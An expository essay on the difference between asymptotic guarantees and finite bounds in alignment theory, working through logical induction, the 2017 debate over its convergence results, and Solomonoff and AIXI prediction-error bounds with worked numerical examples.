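# Asymptotic Guarantees and Finite Bounds in Alignment Theorems

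## What asymptotic guarantees and finite bounds say

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. An alignment theorem is a mathematical statement about how an idealized learner, agent or training process behaves, for example that its beliefs become accurate, or that its choices end up nearly as good as those of someone who knew how the world works from the start.

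Many of the best-known alignment theorems hold only "in the limit" or "up to a constant". An asymptotic guarantee is a theorem that a property holds eventually, or given enough resources, without specifying how much is enough. A finite bound is a theorem that gives an explicit number or formula for the error, harm or resources at a stated time and size. Anyone about to run a real system for a finite time would prefer a finite bound. Often none is known, and getting one usually requires a stronger assumption or a much more laborious proof.

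### One fact in both forms

Suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown probability p. By the weak law of large numbers, the share of heads in n tosses approaches p as n grows. More precisely, for any tolerance ε > 0 and any acceptable chance of failure δ > 0, there is a number N such that, after any n ≥ N tosses, the share of heads lies within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. This is an asymptotic guarantee, since the law establishes that N exists but doesn't give its value.

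In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that does. The chance that the share of heads misses p by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Require this to be no larger than δ, solve for n, and the result is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 the numerator is about 7.601 and the denominator 0.0002, so 38,005 tosses suffice.

That many tosses are sufficient but not necessary. For a fair coin, about 27,000 would be enough. Chebyshev's inequality, which is older and cruder, gives 2.5 million for the same ε and δ. All of these figures are correct upper limits on the number of tosses needed, but the tighter limits are more useful.

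The figure of 38,005 tosses applies to the share of heads at one chosen moment. If the share must stay within 0.01 of p from then on, the chances of failure at every later toss have to be added up. They form a geometric series, and keeping its sum below 0.001 takes about 80,600 tosses.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to fewer cases than the law of large numbers. The law applies to any independently repeated quantity with a finite average, while Hoeffding's inequality also needs a known range. A coin toss has one, since each toss counts as 0 or 1. A lottery ticket that pays a billion dollars with a chance of one in a billion has a much wider range. Its true average is one dollar, but the observed average over a million such tickets is exactly zero with probability 99.9%. Both results still hold for this ticket, but the number of tickets Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square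 of the range, to about 4 × 10²². If we know only that the average is finite, no single N is large enough for every lottery.

### What the waiting time may depend on

The strength of a theorem depends largely on the order of its quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". Convergence to zero means that for every positive ε there is a step N after which the error stays below ε, and N may depend on ε. If the order is reversed, so that one N works for every ε, the error must be exactly zero after step N. An error of 1/n at step n meets only the first condition, because it converges to zero but never reaches it.

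The same swap distinguishes pointwise from uniform convergence. Convergence is pointwise if the waiting time can depend on the case, and uniform if a single waiting time is enough for every case. Hoeffding's bound is uniform over coins because p does not appear in the formula, so 38,005 tosses are enough whether the coin is fair or heavily biased.

*Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2022) illustrates a failure of uniformity with the question of whether all ravens are black. In the easy version, the inquirer assumes that if any raven is not black, she will eventually see one. One sensible method is to answer "yes" until a nonblack raven appears and "no" from then on. This method settles on the truth in every possible world. But if the first nonblack raven is the millionth bird, the method is wrong 999,999 times in a row, and in some worlds the wait is even longer. Lin points out that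 every method for this problem must settle arbitrarily late, or never, in some of the worlds under consideration.

What an inquirer can achieve depends on which worlds are assumed possible. If a white raven can exist but always hide from the inquirer, even pointwise convergence is impossible, because two worlds with different answers produce identical observations. If instead any nonblack ravens are assumed to show up among the first 1,000 birds, 1,000 observations answer the question in every world. Learning theorists call the set of possible worlds or patterns that a learner considers the hypothesis class. Enlarging the class never shortens the common waiting time, and may mean that no common waiting time exists. The same trade-off between generality and finite bounds arises in alignment theorems whose hypothesis class is something like "every world a computer could simulate".

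### Rates and hidden constants

A rate of convergence gives the number of steps after which the error stays below a chosen size. Without one, knowing that a method converges puts no limit on its error at any particular step. For example, a method whose error after n steps is 1/n converges, and so does a method that is useless until step 10^100 and perfect afterwards. The first method's error is down to 1% at step 100. A machine taking a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ steps by now, far too few for the second method to start working. Yet the second method is better by a purely asymptotic standard, because its error eventually reaches zero.

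A rate with an unspecified constant does not solve this problem. Suppose a theorem bounds the error by C/n for some constant C, usually written O(1/n). The first method satisfies it with C = 1 and the second with C = 10^100. The theorem does show how the bound shrinks, since doubling n halves it for a fixed C, but it remains an asymptotic guarantee until someone supplies C.

How much a hidden constant matters depends on where it appears in the formula. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved an inequality similar to Hoeffding's, but for whole distributions instead of single frequencies. The chance that the observed distribution curve strays from the true one by more than ε anywhere is at most C·exp(−2nε²), and they left C unspecified. The best value remained unknown until 1990, when Pascal Massart proved that C = 2 works, which again gives 38,005 observations. If C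 had been a million, the answer would have been about 104,000, and if it had been 10^100, about 1.2 million. The required number of observations grows only with the logarithm of C in this bound, but in proportion to C in the bound C/n.

An unspecified constant can be even worse inside an exponent. One classical form of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, has a relative error of order exp(−c·√(log x)) for some unspecified c > 0. If c is half as large as hoped, the x at which this bound reaches a given accuracy rises to its fourth power, for example from 10⁶ to 10²⁴.

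People usually leave constants unspecified because they are tedious to compute, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) remarks in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*. Bounds with unspecified constants are also more robust. The project's description, IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* (IPAM is a mathematics institute in Los Angeles), says that they survive minor slips in the argument, whereas one arithmetic error in an explicit bound can spoil every bound that follows. Tao wants to join many papers with explicit bounds into one living "spreadsheet" written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proofs. If that works, explicit bounds will lose some of these disadvantages.

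Sometimes, though, the difficulty is not tedium. A computable rate is a rate of convergence that some program can calculate, and there are convergent sequences that have none. Ernst Specker gave the first example in 1949. One version goes like this:

1. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. At step n, run the first n programs for n steps each, and add up 2^(−k) for every program k that has stopped.
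3. The total never falls and never exceeds 1, so it converges.

If a program could calculate the rate, it could give us a step N, at least as large as k, from which the total stays within less than 2^(−k) of its limit. If program k has not stopped by step N, it never will, because stopping later would raise the total by 2^(−k), which is more than the distance left to the limit. We could therefore use the rate to decide which programs ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this. So the sequence converges and has a rate, but no program can compute it. A conjecture that demands a computable rate for a theorem about a process like this one is therefore false.

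### Provers, proof checkers and the statement they start from

A prover is an AI system that searches for proofs. A proof checker is an ordinary program that tests each step of a finished proof against the rules of logic. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. The prover starts from a formal statement, which is a conjecture written in a language the checker can read, with a placeholder for the proof. The prover fills in the placeholder, and the checker accepts or rejects the result.

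Provers have improved a lot in 2026. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported an agent that settled 9 of 353 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, at a few hundred dollars each. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers of new results. Its models had worked on each for an average of three hours (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was released as Lean code with no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

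That code is 17 million lines long, and nobody is going to read it all, but nobody has to. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, checking the statement and the proof separately. Several independent checkers went through the proof. For the statement, the communities relied on a short definition already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and on two tools that confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

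The statement needs this separate treatment because a checker cannot compare it with what its author meant. A Lean certificate establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that it leaves open whether the statement means what its author thinks. Xena's blog post on reading such certificates, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The gap can also arise without any error. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed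 that it did. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Conjectures* that such gaps are common enough that the maintainers of Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, inspect by hand any proof of an open conjecture.

An asymptotic conjecture has a milder form of the same problem. It is correct but weak, and a prover proves only what is written. If the conjecture is that a learner's error tends to zero, a valid proof may cover a learner that is useless until step 10^100. The proof may show by contradiction that there is a step N after which the error stays below a given tolerance, in which case it gives no value for N. Even if the proof does construct an N, a Lean theorem of the form "there is an N" lets later theorems use the fact that N exists, but not the value the proof found.

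Asking for a specific number adds the risk that the number is wrong. If the coin example used 20,000 tosses instead of 38,005, the claim would be false, since a fair coin would miss by 0.01 or more about 0.5% of the time, five times the permitted rate. The asymptotic version would still be true, because it doesn't specify a number of tosses. But a refutation of the finite claim by a prover is useful, because it shows the user that the number needs to be raised.

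In alignment theory, the choice between asymptotic guarantees and finite bounds comes up mainly in three families of theorems. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, and its central results describe how those probabilities behave in the limit. AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable world at once, and the results about it include both limits and explicit bounds whose constants can be enormous. Learning-theoretic alignment uses bounds on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy chosen with full knowledge. Anyone who uses a theorem from these families, or gives a prover a new one to prove, needs to find out what its waiting time depends on and decide whether their purpose can tolerate not knowing that time. If it can't, they need to find a finite version, plug in realistic sizes, and state the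 conjecture so that proving a weaker result doesn't count.

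## Reading the logical induction theorems

Someone who can't compute the 87,653rd digit of π on the spot can still reasonably give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because the digit follows from the definition of π, and anyone who accepts the definition must be certain of everything that follows from it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) define a standard for handling such uncertainty well, give an algorithm that meets it, and derive twelve groups of good properties from the standard alone. They hoped logical induction would help researchers get guarantees for AI systems that reason about programs and about their own beliefs.

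### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues set up the problem as a betting market. Every mathematical sentence has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price of the share, so at a probability of 30% anyone can buy or sell at 30 cents. Each day, a slow but reliable source of proofs extends a list of theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

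A trader is a program that outputs an order for each day, specifying how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell depending on the prices so far. Its running time on day n can grow only polynomially, for example like n² or n⁵. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. Continuity is required because some sentences are about the market itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

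We score a trader by valuing its holdings in every plausible world. A world is an assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences, and it is plausible on a given day if it fits the theorems listed so far under the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these valuations, over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader's worst valuation would be a loss of less than $5, and from then on it would gain 50 cents a day forever.

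The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion. The definition contains no numerical bound, so a trader that takes a trillion dollars from the market and then stops has not exploited it.

### The algorithm

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, since there are infinitely many traders and their orders depend on the prices they are trying to beat. The algorithm goes like this:

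1. List all the traders, by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial and cutting the program off when it exceeds the time that the polynomial allows.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars.
3. Combine all the copies into one supertrader, multiplying the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day.
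4. On day n, search for prices at which the supertrader's order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

Step 4 always succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to the rule "raise the price of whatever the supertrader buys, and lower the price of whatever it sells", with prices kept between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so some set of prices is left unchanged by it. At those prices the supertrader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries rational prices one after another until it gets close enough.

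Over all days, the supertrader therefore gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. Suppose some trader exploits the market. A copy of it with a large enough budget would exploit the market too, and the supertrader holds a fixed positive fraction of that copy. All the other copies together can reduce the supertrader's profit by at most $2. A fixed positive fraction of an unlimited profit, minus $2, is still unlimited, which contradicts the limit of $1, so no trader exploits the market.

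The factors 2^(−k−b) are prior weights, the shares of the initial budget that the algorithm gives each strategy. The proof works for any positive weights that shrink fast enough, but any finite bound depends on their actual values.

### Where the theorems hide a waiting time

The most basic theorem is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. That is, for every sentence and every ε > 0 there is a day N after which the price stays within ε of its limit, where N may depend on the sentence, ε and the inductor. The proof is by contradiction. If the price of some sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, with less than a dollar at risk. The criterion rules this out, so the swings must stop. The proof gives no bound on when they stop or how many there are.

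A companion theorem, limit coherence, shows that the prices of provable sentences tend to 1, those of refutable sentences tend to 0, and the limit prices together obey the laws of probability. A related result shows that if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limit price is at least C·2^(−κ) away from both 0 and 1, where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This bound applies only to the limit price, not to the price at any finite stage. The constant C is also unspecified, and no program can compute κ in general.

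Provability induction is the theorem that makes logical induction interesting. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof of this. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ can be proved by running the program, but that may take until long after day n. The theorem covers any sequence of theorems that a fast program can write down, and it implies that the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1. That is, for every such sequence and every ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every n > N, the price of φₙ on day n is above 1 − ε. For large n, the inductor therefore prices φₙ near $1 by day n, possibly long before the program finishes running on input n.

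Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as learning "in a timely manner", which is easy to misread. "Timely" means that the price is right by day n rather than by the day when the proof of φₙ is found. They note that their definition places no requirement on how large N gets.

The theorem on pseudorandom sequences in "Logical Induction" is asymptotic in its assumption as well as its conclusion. Take the digits of π at certain very distant positions, and suppose that the share of 7s tends to 10% on every subsequence a fast method can pick out. The theorem then says that the price of "this digit is a 7" also tends to 10%. No finite amount of data can confirm the assumption, so a user of the theorem has to take it on trust.

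Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses in their introduction, where they write that the properties hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit" and call the algorithm impractical. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) had already rejected coherence in the limit as too weak, because it puts no constraint on the probabilities at any finite stage. A method could assign arbitrary probabilities to a theorem until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Such a method would be useless to someone who wants to estimate the result of a computation without running it.

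They addressed this by considering whole sequences of sentences. Inductive coherence requires, among other things, that if a fast program lists triples of sentences, with exactly one sentence in each triple provably true, then the sum of the three probabilities for the nth triple at stage n approaches 1 as n grows. This rules out the method that waits for proofs, since the proofs can come arbitrarily long after stage n. But the condition only constrains the limit, so the probabilities at any particular stage can still be bad.

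### What the criterion leaves open

A theorem in *Logical Induction* is the clearest evidence of how little the criterion constrains prices. If two computable markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor that remains one after every price on day 23 is set to zero.

To prove this, suppose the two markets agree from day N on, and some trader exploits the original market. We can build a new trader for the altered market by writing the original prices from before day N into its code and having it use them wherever the old trader would look up an early price. From day N on, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their results differ only by a fixed amount from the earlier days. A fixed difference doesn't change whether a trader's results are bounded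 below or above, so the new trader exploits the altered market.

The argument holds for any finite N, however large. Someone could set every price to zero for the first 10^100 days and still have a logical inductor, so no useful statement about a particular day can be true of all logical inductors. For example, the conjecture "in every logical inductor, from day 1,000,000 on, the price of φₙ on day n is above 90 cents" is false for every sequence φₙ, because setting all prices to zero for the first 1,000,000 days gives a counterexample. A finite bound has to be about a particular algorithm or include an assumption that rules out such tampering.

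This freedom extends to late days. *the set of logical inductors is not convex* compares two logical inductors over the same axioms. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence in market P on day n is below 50 cents". In P itself, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 50 cents, because any other stable price would give traders an easy profit. A second market, Q, uses the same algorithm but includes all the traders that have enough time to compute P's prices. Q's price for φₙ on day n tends to $1 if φₙ is true and $0 if it is false. Both markets satisfy the criterion, but their prices for φₙ on day n differ by about 50 cents for all large n. The average of the two markets fails the criterion, because its prices settle near 75 cents for the true φₙ and 25 cents for the false ones, so a trader can tell from the price whether φₙ is true and profit by betting accordingly.

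The amount of computation in a "day" also varies. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, keeping only the days numbered 2^(2^n) from any logical inductor gives a market that no exponential-time trader can exploit. The first five kept days are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. A trader with polynomial time on day 2^(2^n) has enough time to run an exponential-time strategy on input n, so the original market already withstood all of those strategies. The new market has the same prices with most of the days left out, even though the theorem sounds much stronger. A claim about what happens "by day n" therefore means little unless it also gives the computing time per day. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this open even for their own algorithm, since its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices.

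*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a market fails the criterion if it posts the limit prices from day one and never changes them. This is the strangest of the later results, because every sentence's price converges to its limit, so one might expect the limit prices to make the best logical inductor. The trader that beats this market buys longer and longer combinations of sentences, in larger amounts as the prices fall. Along at least one infinite sequence of truth values, the price of the combination at least halves with each added sentence. Buying one share of the combination at every stage would therefore cost at most 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, or $1 in total, while each of those infinitely many shares is worth $1 in the world where the whole sequence holds.

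This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the profit is a best-case valuation and the shares behind it need never pay out. But together with the finite-change theorem, it shows that a market with 10^100 days of worthless prices can satisfy the criterion while the fully coherent limit prices fail it. So whether a market satisfies the criterion is a poor guide to how accurate its prices are on any given day.

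### Why no program can compute the waiting time

An obvious repair would be to fix one inductor and supply the missing N as a formula in the sentence and the tolerance. For the convergence of prices, no such formula exists if a program is supposed to evaluate it. Assume that the axioms are consistent and can describe computer programs, as those of arithmetic can. The proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and return a day from which its price stays within 1/4 of its limit.
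2. Run the market up to that day and look at the price. A provable sentence has limit 1, so its price is at least 3/4. A refutable sentence has limit 0, so its price is at most 1/4. Answer "yes" if the price is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This gives a program S that always stops, answers "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one.
3. By Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence δ that is provably equivalent to "S answers 'no' to δ".
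4. If S answers "no" to δ, a record of the run proves that it does. That makes δ provable, so S should have answered "yes". If S answers "yes", the record refutes δ, so S should have answered "no". Both cases are impossible, so the program in step 1 can't exist.

This argument assumes only that a program can compute the market's prices and that those prices converge to 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones. It therefore applies to every computable method that is coherent in the limit. As with Specker's sequence, the limit exists, but no program can compute how long prices take to get close to it.

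Garrabrant and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that there is no computable waiting time even if it only has to be correct for provable sentences. If there were one, a program could take any sentence and run two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a day on which the price is lower than the waiting time allows for a provable sentence. If the sentence is provable, only the search for a proof can succeed. If it isn't, its limit price is below $1, so the price search eventually succeeds. The program would therefore decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do. This argument needs the result that unprovable sentences have limit prices below $1. Without it, a market that priced everything at $1 forever would have a waiting time of zero for every theorem.

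Both proofs rule out a single program that computes the waiting time for every sentence. For any one sentence and tolerance, the waiting time is a whole number, so some program prints it, though we may be unable to tell which one. The proofs also don't rule out weaker finite statements such as metastability, which guarantees a long stretch of nearly constant probabilities by a computable time, but not that they will stay that way.

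### The 2017 dispute

In 2017 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that all this should count heavily against the theory, and several researchers replied. The main reply came from the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked out a similar construction for forecasting.

Nostalgebraist objected to the definition of exploitation because it depends only on whether a trader can make an infinite profit, not on how quickly the market closes the gap that the trader was using. Every theorem built on this definition is therefore only pointwise, and given infinitely many patterns, there may be no day by which the inductor has learned them all. On any given day, only finitely many traders have joined the supertrader, so without more information we can't tell whether they include the one responsible for the pattern we care about.

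If the algorithm stopped adding new traders after some number far too large to write out in ordinary notation, then according to nostalgebraist it would lose all its guarantees, since they rest on the full infinite list, but no price that anyone will ever see would change. So the guarantees can't be what makes the algorithm good or bad in practice. Nostalgebraist compared the theorems to a proof that one can find a root of an equation by trying all the rational numbers in an arbitrary order. That method eventually gets arbitrarily close to a root, as Newton's method does, but only Newton's method is useful.

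Kosoy answered that half of theoretical computer science is asymptotic, and that the paper offers an existence proof. Before 2016 it wasn't clear that any computable method could have all these properties together. The comparison with root-finding fails here because it is trivial that a root-finding method can converge. Rates of convergence can be left to later papers. Kosoy's example was a classic theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on when two people's forecasts come to agree. It also gives no rates, and hundreds of papers cite it.

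Kosoy replied that no learner can converge uniformly. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until some very late date, no learner can tell them apart before then, as in the earlier example of the late nonblack raven. Bayesian learners have the same limitation, since they take longer to accept a hypothesis with a lower prior weight.

Another participant showed why the demand fails for markets in particular. The last three digits of some enormous computation have 1,000 possible values. If nothing favours one value over another, a share in each costs about a tenth of a cent, including the share in the correct value. A trader that has the correct value in its code by chance multiplies its money by 1,000. Larger computations and longer strings of digits always exist, so there is no day after which every trader's winnings stay below the same fixed multiple of its stake.

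Another participant thought the comparison with the rest of computer science was too generous. An asymptotic result is encouraging when similar results usually come with good finite behaviour. A slow polynomial-time algorithm is encouraging, for example, because people often find faster ones. But for logical induction, we know that there is no computable bound on how long prices take to get close to their limits, so a better algorithm won't provide one. The subtler theorems, such as provability induction, are supposed to make up for this, but they also guarantee only that something happens eventually.

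Kosoy denied that truncating the list of traders destroys every guarantee. A market that considers only the first million traders still can't lose an unlimited amount to any of them. Provability induction for one sequence and one ε needs only one trader, so if that trader is on the list, the conclusion holds for that sequence to within ε. Nostalgebraist replied that the theorems guarantee infinitely many properties, that the truncated market keeps only finitely many of them, and that no one can tell from the published theorems which ones it keeps.

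Nostalgebraist is right about the theorems as stated. The finite-change theorem supports this, since the guarantees hold no matter what goes wrong on the days we will see, and so depend entirely on later days. Kosoy is right that uniformity over all traders is too much to ask, and agreed that not being exploited is too weak a property on its own. Kosoy then moved the discussion forward by extracting a finite statement from the construction.

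### A finite bound on winnings

Give trader k the prior weight ξ(k) and budget c the weight ζ(c), with each set of weights adding up to 1. Suppose that trader k's net worth stays above −b dollars in every plausible world up to some day. Then, by Kosoy's bound, its winnings up to that day are at most

Σ ζ(c)·c / (ξ(k) · Σ_{c>b} ζ(c)),

where the sum on top runs over all budgets c.

To derive the bound, suppose the algorithm finds exact prices, so the supertrader never makes a profit. A copy with budget c can lose at most c dollars, so all the copies together, each scaled by its weight, can lose at most Σ ζ(c)·c. Since the supertrader doesn't gain, no group of copies can win more than the others lose. Trader k's losses never reach b dollars, so every copy of it with a budget above b trades exactly as trader k does. The combined weight of those copies is the denominator of the formula. Their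 weight times trader k's winnings can't exceed the numerator, and dividing gives the bound.

With ξ(k) = 2^(−k) and ζ(c) = 2^(−c), the numerator is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2 and the denominator is 2^(−k)·2^(−b). The bound becomes

winnings ≤ 2 · 2^k · 2^b.

For the twentieth trader on the list, with less than a dollar at risk, k = 20 and b = 1, so its winnings are at most 2 · 1,048,576 · 2, or about $4.2 million. The published algorithm uses approximate prices that let the supertrader gain up to a dollar, which raises the first factor from 2 to 3 and the limit to about $6.3 million. The bound covers trades from day k on, when trader k joins.

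This makes the convergence theorem partly finite. In the earlier example, a sentence's price swings between below 40 cents and above 60 cents. A trader can gradually buy one share as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents and gradually sell it as the price rises from 55 to 60. This strategy satisfies the continuity requirement and earns at least 10 cents per full swing. If this is trader 20, there can be at most about 42 million such swings after day 20, whereas the original theorem established only that the number is finite.

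The bound limits the number of swings but not when they happen. The last one could come on day 10^100, and the proof about waiting times shows that no general formula can exclude this. Learning theorists call this type of result a mistake bound, and Solomonoff's bound on the total error of universal prediction is similar. The bound on swings also answers the truncation argument, because the bound for trader 20 depends only on the weights and the prices so far, so it still holds if the list is cut off at trader 10^100.

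Nostalgebraist's remaining objection was to the order of the list, which the published algorithm leaves arbitrary. If the method works because of a "good" order, the results that matter are those about that order. The limit on a trader's winnings depends heavily on the order. Suppose the algorithm lists programs from shortest to longest and halves the weight at each place. There are about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so a trader with a 20-bit program is roughly the millionth on the list, and the limit on its winnings has more than 300,000 digits. Kosoy suggested weighting each trader by 2^(−L) instead, where L is the length of its program in bits. The same trader then has weight 2^(−20), and the limit is back to $4.2 million. But 20 bits is very short for a program, and for one of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the limit is about 4 × 10³⁰¹ dollars.

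## Reading the theorems about AIXI and universal prediction

Kosoy's limit on a trader's winnings doubles with every extra bit in the trader's program. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff proved a bound that grows much more slowly, in proportion to program length, for a learner that only predicts. The bound covers every source of data that a computer could simulate. AIXI is roughly Solomonoff's predictor with the ability to act. The bound still holds for AIXI, but it no longer gives much reason to expect good behaviour.

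### A finite bound on prediction error

The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Solomonoff's predictor gives each possible source a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the source. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each bit, and its forecast is the weighted average of the sources' forecasts.

Let μ be the true source. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability of a 0 and the true one, and square it. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states Solomonoff's theorem as follows: the sum of these squares over all steps, averaged over the sequences that μ can produce, is at most

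(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + O(1).

For K = 1,000 the first term is about 347, however long the sequence runs. The proof has three steps:

1. The true source is one of the sources in the average. The predictor therefore gives every finite sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that μ gives it.
2. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then at most K·ln 2, or about 693.
3. Averaged over μ's sequences, this logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and each term is at least twice the squared error at that step. Halving 693 gives 347.

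*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound as K·ln 2, without the factor of 1/2, because it adds up the errors for both possible bits. Anyone comparing finite bounds has to check for such differences, which wouldn't matter in a statement about limits.

If the source always produces the same sequence, we can count wrong guesses directly. A wrong guess means the predictor gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it gives to the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−1,000), so there are at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

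For random sources, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) converts the total squared error into a bound on the number of large errors. If the squared errors add up to c on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error exceeds ε at no more than c/(εδ) steps. For c = 347, δ = 0.01 and errors of more than 0.1 (so ε = 0.01), the bound is about 3.5 million steps. A sharper inequality that Hutter quotes lowers the bound to about 70,000.

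These results do not give the time of the last serious error. Hutter notes that after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". For example, a source can print zeros while it runs some other program, and ones after that program stops. Such a source is only slightly longer than the program it runs. After a very long stretch of zeros, the predictor assigns nearly all its probability to another zero, so the first 1 is a serious error. The longest running time among programs of at most n bits that eventually stop grows faster than any computable function of n, so no computable function of K can bound the time of the last serious error.

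The error doesn't have to shrink steadily. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, the predictor's probability of a 0 is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. This probability is small for most large n but jumps up whenever n has a short description. The predictor therefore gives a 0 a higher probability after 2²⁰ ones than after a typical number of ones of about the same size.

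Hutter also gives a bound on future errors, which can be much smaller than the bound on total errors. It depends on how many more bits it takes to describe the source once the data so far are known. Suppose every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows about a million errors. After one picture, describing the source takes only a few more bits, so the bound on the remaining errors is a small constant.

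### The choice of machine and the cost of approximation

The value of K depends on the programming language, or more precisely on which universal machine runs the programs. A program for one machine also works on another with a translator in front of it, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to K. A 10,000-bit translator would raise the bound by about 3,466 for every source. That increase is tolerable for a sequence of a million bits, but it makes the bound useless for one of 1,000 bits. Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary.

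A greater difficulty is that no program can compute the predictor. According to *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), computable functions can approximate its prior better and better, but there is no computable bound on the remaining error. No other program can match the predictor on every computable source, either. For any program that predicts bits, a second program can run it and always print the bit to which the first assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, and the first program is wrong about it at every step.

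What survives in an approximation? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure how far a predictor falls short of Solomonoff's by η, its average extra loss in bits on data drawn from the weighted average of all sources. For a source of complexity K, they bound its total squared error, counted over both bits, by about

1.1 · (K + η·2^K).

With K = 1,000 and η = 0.01, this comes to about 10²⁹⁹. They also prove that the exponential term is unavoidable for infinitely many sources, because an approximation can be very bad on data to which the average gives little probability. For example, an opening stretch of data might have probability 2^(−20) under the average, and an approximation might replace the next 10,485 forecasts with coin flips. This would add at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, but for a source that always begins that way, all 10,485 forecasts would be coin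 flips.

Averaged over sources according to their prior weights, however, the extra error is at most 0.7η, or 0.007 in this example. Both bounds are correct and apply to the same predictor. Which one matters depends on whether the user cares about typical sources or a particular one, such as a rare situation where failure would be disastrous. Li and Teng suggest giving important sources a fixed share λ of the training data. The error on them then grows with η/λ instead of η·2^K. With λ = 1% and η = 0.01, η/λ is 1. They developed and drafted all their proofs with AI tools and then checked them, so current AI tools can already produce bounds of this kind.

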